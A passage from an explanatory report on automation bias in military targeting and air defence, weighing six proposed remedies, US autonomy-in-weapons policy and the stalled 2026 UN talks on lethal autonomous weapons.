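| Training | Rote drills, according to critics | Repeated warnings that the equipment can fail and that the watch is responsible |

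The comparison shows that two services can use very similar automation in different ways, but it is much weaker evidence that the Navy's way is safer. Kahn and colleagues accept that the *Vincennes* disaster happened under a policy that favoured human decisions. They published in November 2024, and a month later the *Gettysburg*, another Aegis ship, shot down an American jet. The two services also operate in different airspace, and the comparison doesn't include how many friendly aircraft each service's crews identified correctly.

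A Navy training manual from 1991 helps to explain how a sceptical organisation can still go wrong. It warned that the IFF equipment might well be faulty, and told crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. But if time was short and no correct reply came, the manual said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." Crews therefore learned to treat a missing reply as a sign of an enemy when they had no time to investigate, even though they had been taught to doubt the equipment.

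Kahn and colleagues recommend setting qualification standards for users and renewing them where necessary after an upgrade. They also recommend consistent design and regular policy reviews. These are sensible inferences from past accidents, but the researchers did not test them.

Kahn argues separately that armed forces are unusually well placed to manage such risks because they control their users' training, procedures and testing. A survey published by GAO in October 2026 raises doubts about whether they use that control. It covered officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including software that identifies targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the department's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether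 anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that helps to teach those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, which could limit the training that human review relies on.

### Six remedies and how well they are tested

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training with deliberate system errors | Trust in a system that is nearly always right | Tested in a laboratory |
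| Displaying the age and source of data | Outdated or copied information | Proposed, though researchers have tested a related display with pilots |
| A second, independent source | Agreement that comes from a single origin | Proposed, with support from probability theory |
| Holding fire when a sensor fails | Treating a missing reply as evidence | One improvised order in 2003 |
| Limits on where automatic mode may be used | Wrong labels in mixed airspace | In use, without a controlled test |
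| Caps on approvals per reviewer | Hurried review | Proposed for targeting, in use in medicine |

Training with deliberate errors has the most direct evidence. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated control system with software that diagnosed the system's faults. Those who met a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the information needed to verify the software's advice than the others did, though still not all of it. Skitka's students, who had only been told about automation bias, missed as many unannounced events as before.

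A laboratory study of 24 people is weak evidence about missile crews, and people who check more won't necessarily fire less often at the wrong target. Too many planted errors could also teach a crew to reject good advice. But planted errors also let commanders measure how often a crew misses them. If a crew catches all of 30 independent planted errors, its true rate of missing such errors is probably below 10%, at 95% confidence.

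Displaying the age and source of the data would help reviewers who have time to look but can't tell what data a label is based on. In the nearest test, reported in John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), thirty flight instructors flew a simulator with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw its confidence level at each moment. The second group stalled less often and was more likely to change a response that wasn't working.

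A targeting file would need to show the date of the last observation that supports its label, because confidence in the label does not indicate how old the evidence is. Even the date may not be enough if most files are old. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 files depend on observations from more than two years ago, and ten of the 1,000 are wrong. A reviewer who investigates every old file will find at most one mistake for every 60 files checked.

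A second source is a check on the first only if it could contradict it. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students did no better than individuals, but both members of a pair used the same aid and gauges, so the experiment tested the effect of adding a second person, not a second source. For a building, a business listing would count as an independent source, but another analyst reading the same database would not. Finding an independent source takes time, so the requirement is easier to apply to buildings than to incoming missiles.

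The case for holding fire when a sensor fails follows from the formula that weighs missed threats against false engagements. Suppose the odds that an approaching aircraft is hostile are 1 to 100, and a missing IFF reply multiplies them by 50 when the ship's receiver works, which raises the probability of an attacker to 33%. A crew that considers a missed threat ten times as bad as a false engagement should fire when the probability is above 9%, so it fires. If the receiver is dead, the missing reply carries no information and the probability stays at about 1%, so the same crew should hold fire. Holding fire would let the rare attacker through, but firing would bring down about a hundred harmless aircraft for each attacker.

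Such a rule works only if the crew knows about the fault, and the new watch on the *Gettysburg* did not know. The rule also needs an exception for tracks that other evidence identifies, such as an object moving in a way that no aircraft can. The Air Force's 2003 order went further by barring Patriot from firing without permission, but it was never tested against an incoming missile.

Commanders can limit automatic mode by place, period or type of target, and they can lift those limits just as quickly. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius, an American drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. That safeguard lasts only as long as the armed forces that buy the drone keep it.

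Capping the number of approvals each reviewer can give reduces the pressure from a queue, because a commander who wants more approvals has to find more reviewers or wait. American medical rules similarly allow one person to screen no more than 100 slides for signs of cancer in 24 hours, and require at least eight hours for that many. Without a minimum period, a reviewer could approve the day's quota in ten minutes. A cap would do little for someone like the Lavender officer, who seems to have had time to spare but nothing to check.

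### What American policy requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported that its stated aim was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", including failures in how people and machines work together. The current version dates from 2023. According to the Department of Defense, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment unless it falls under a specific exemption.

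The directive also requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security notes that this phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. That is a good reason, since a gun that stops incoming rockets must fire too quickly for the kind of review that a strike on a building should get. But the phrase sets no minimum for review time or independent information, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a unit has complied.

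The line between the directive's categories is also uncertain. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. *Just Security* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the operator's original choice still allows the drones to search the area for tanks one by one. *Just Security* also finds it unclear where AI that plans operations and proposes actions would fall, because the directive's categories are about weapons.

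The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed by the end of September, but by the end of November there was no public report of a new version. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon that fires first and lets a person stop the next shot might meet that definition. The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. That leaves a supplier with Anthropic's objections less room to enforce them once its model is in service.

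A new version of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, approved in April without announcement, looks ahead to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It describes current practice as a person initiating the action. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That reply describes the present, so it doesn't contradict the passage about future systems. But moving people from initiating actions to monitoring them could let an action go ahead when the person does nothing.

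On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives that can't pass bills, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results, and that human approval may not be enough to keep control of the decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

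The warning fits the arithmetic of review queues and Manson's reporting from the war with Iran, but the hearing did not test it. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon or a company that sells targeting software, so the people who could have said how long reviews take were absent.

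### International commitments

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision-support software as well as weapons. States that endorse it say they will train people to understand what such systems can and can't do, so that those people can make sound judgments and resist automation bias. They also say that their defence staff should be able to audit the data and methods behind a system, and that it should be possible to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These commitments address competence and, to some extent, information. They are not legally binding, and no outside body checks whether states keep them.

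The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers, are discussing binding rules on lethal autonomous weapons. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026).

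The conference ended before dawn on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Russia's procedural objections had already forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

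As a compromise, the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) also quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross, which regretted a missed opportunity. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

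Limits on where and for how long a weapon may fire by itself would address a failure like the one that killed the F/A-18 pilot in 2003, but they would do much less about human approvals that add no check. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, which leaves out software like Lavender or Maven as long as a person approves each target. Kahn notes that the experts' draft mentions automation bias, so an instrument could still set conditions for the people who supervise a weapon. Bode and Watts worry that states will treat current air-defence practice as the standard for adequate human control. An instrument built on that standard could accept an operator who has a few seconds to decide, one screen and no way to check what it shows.
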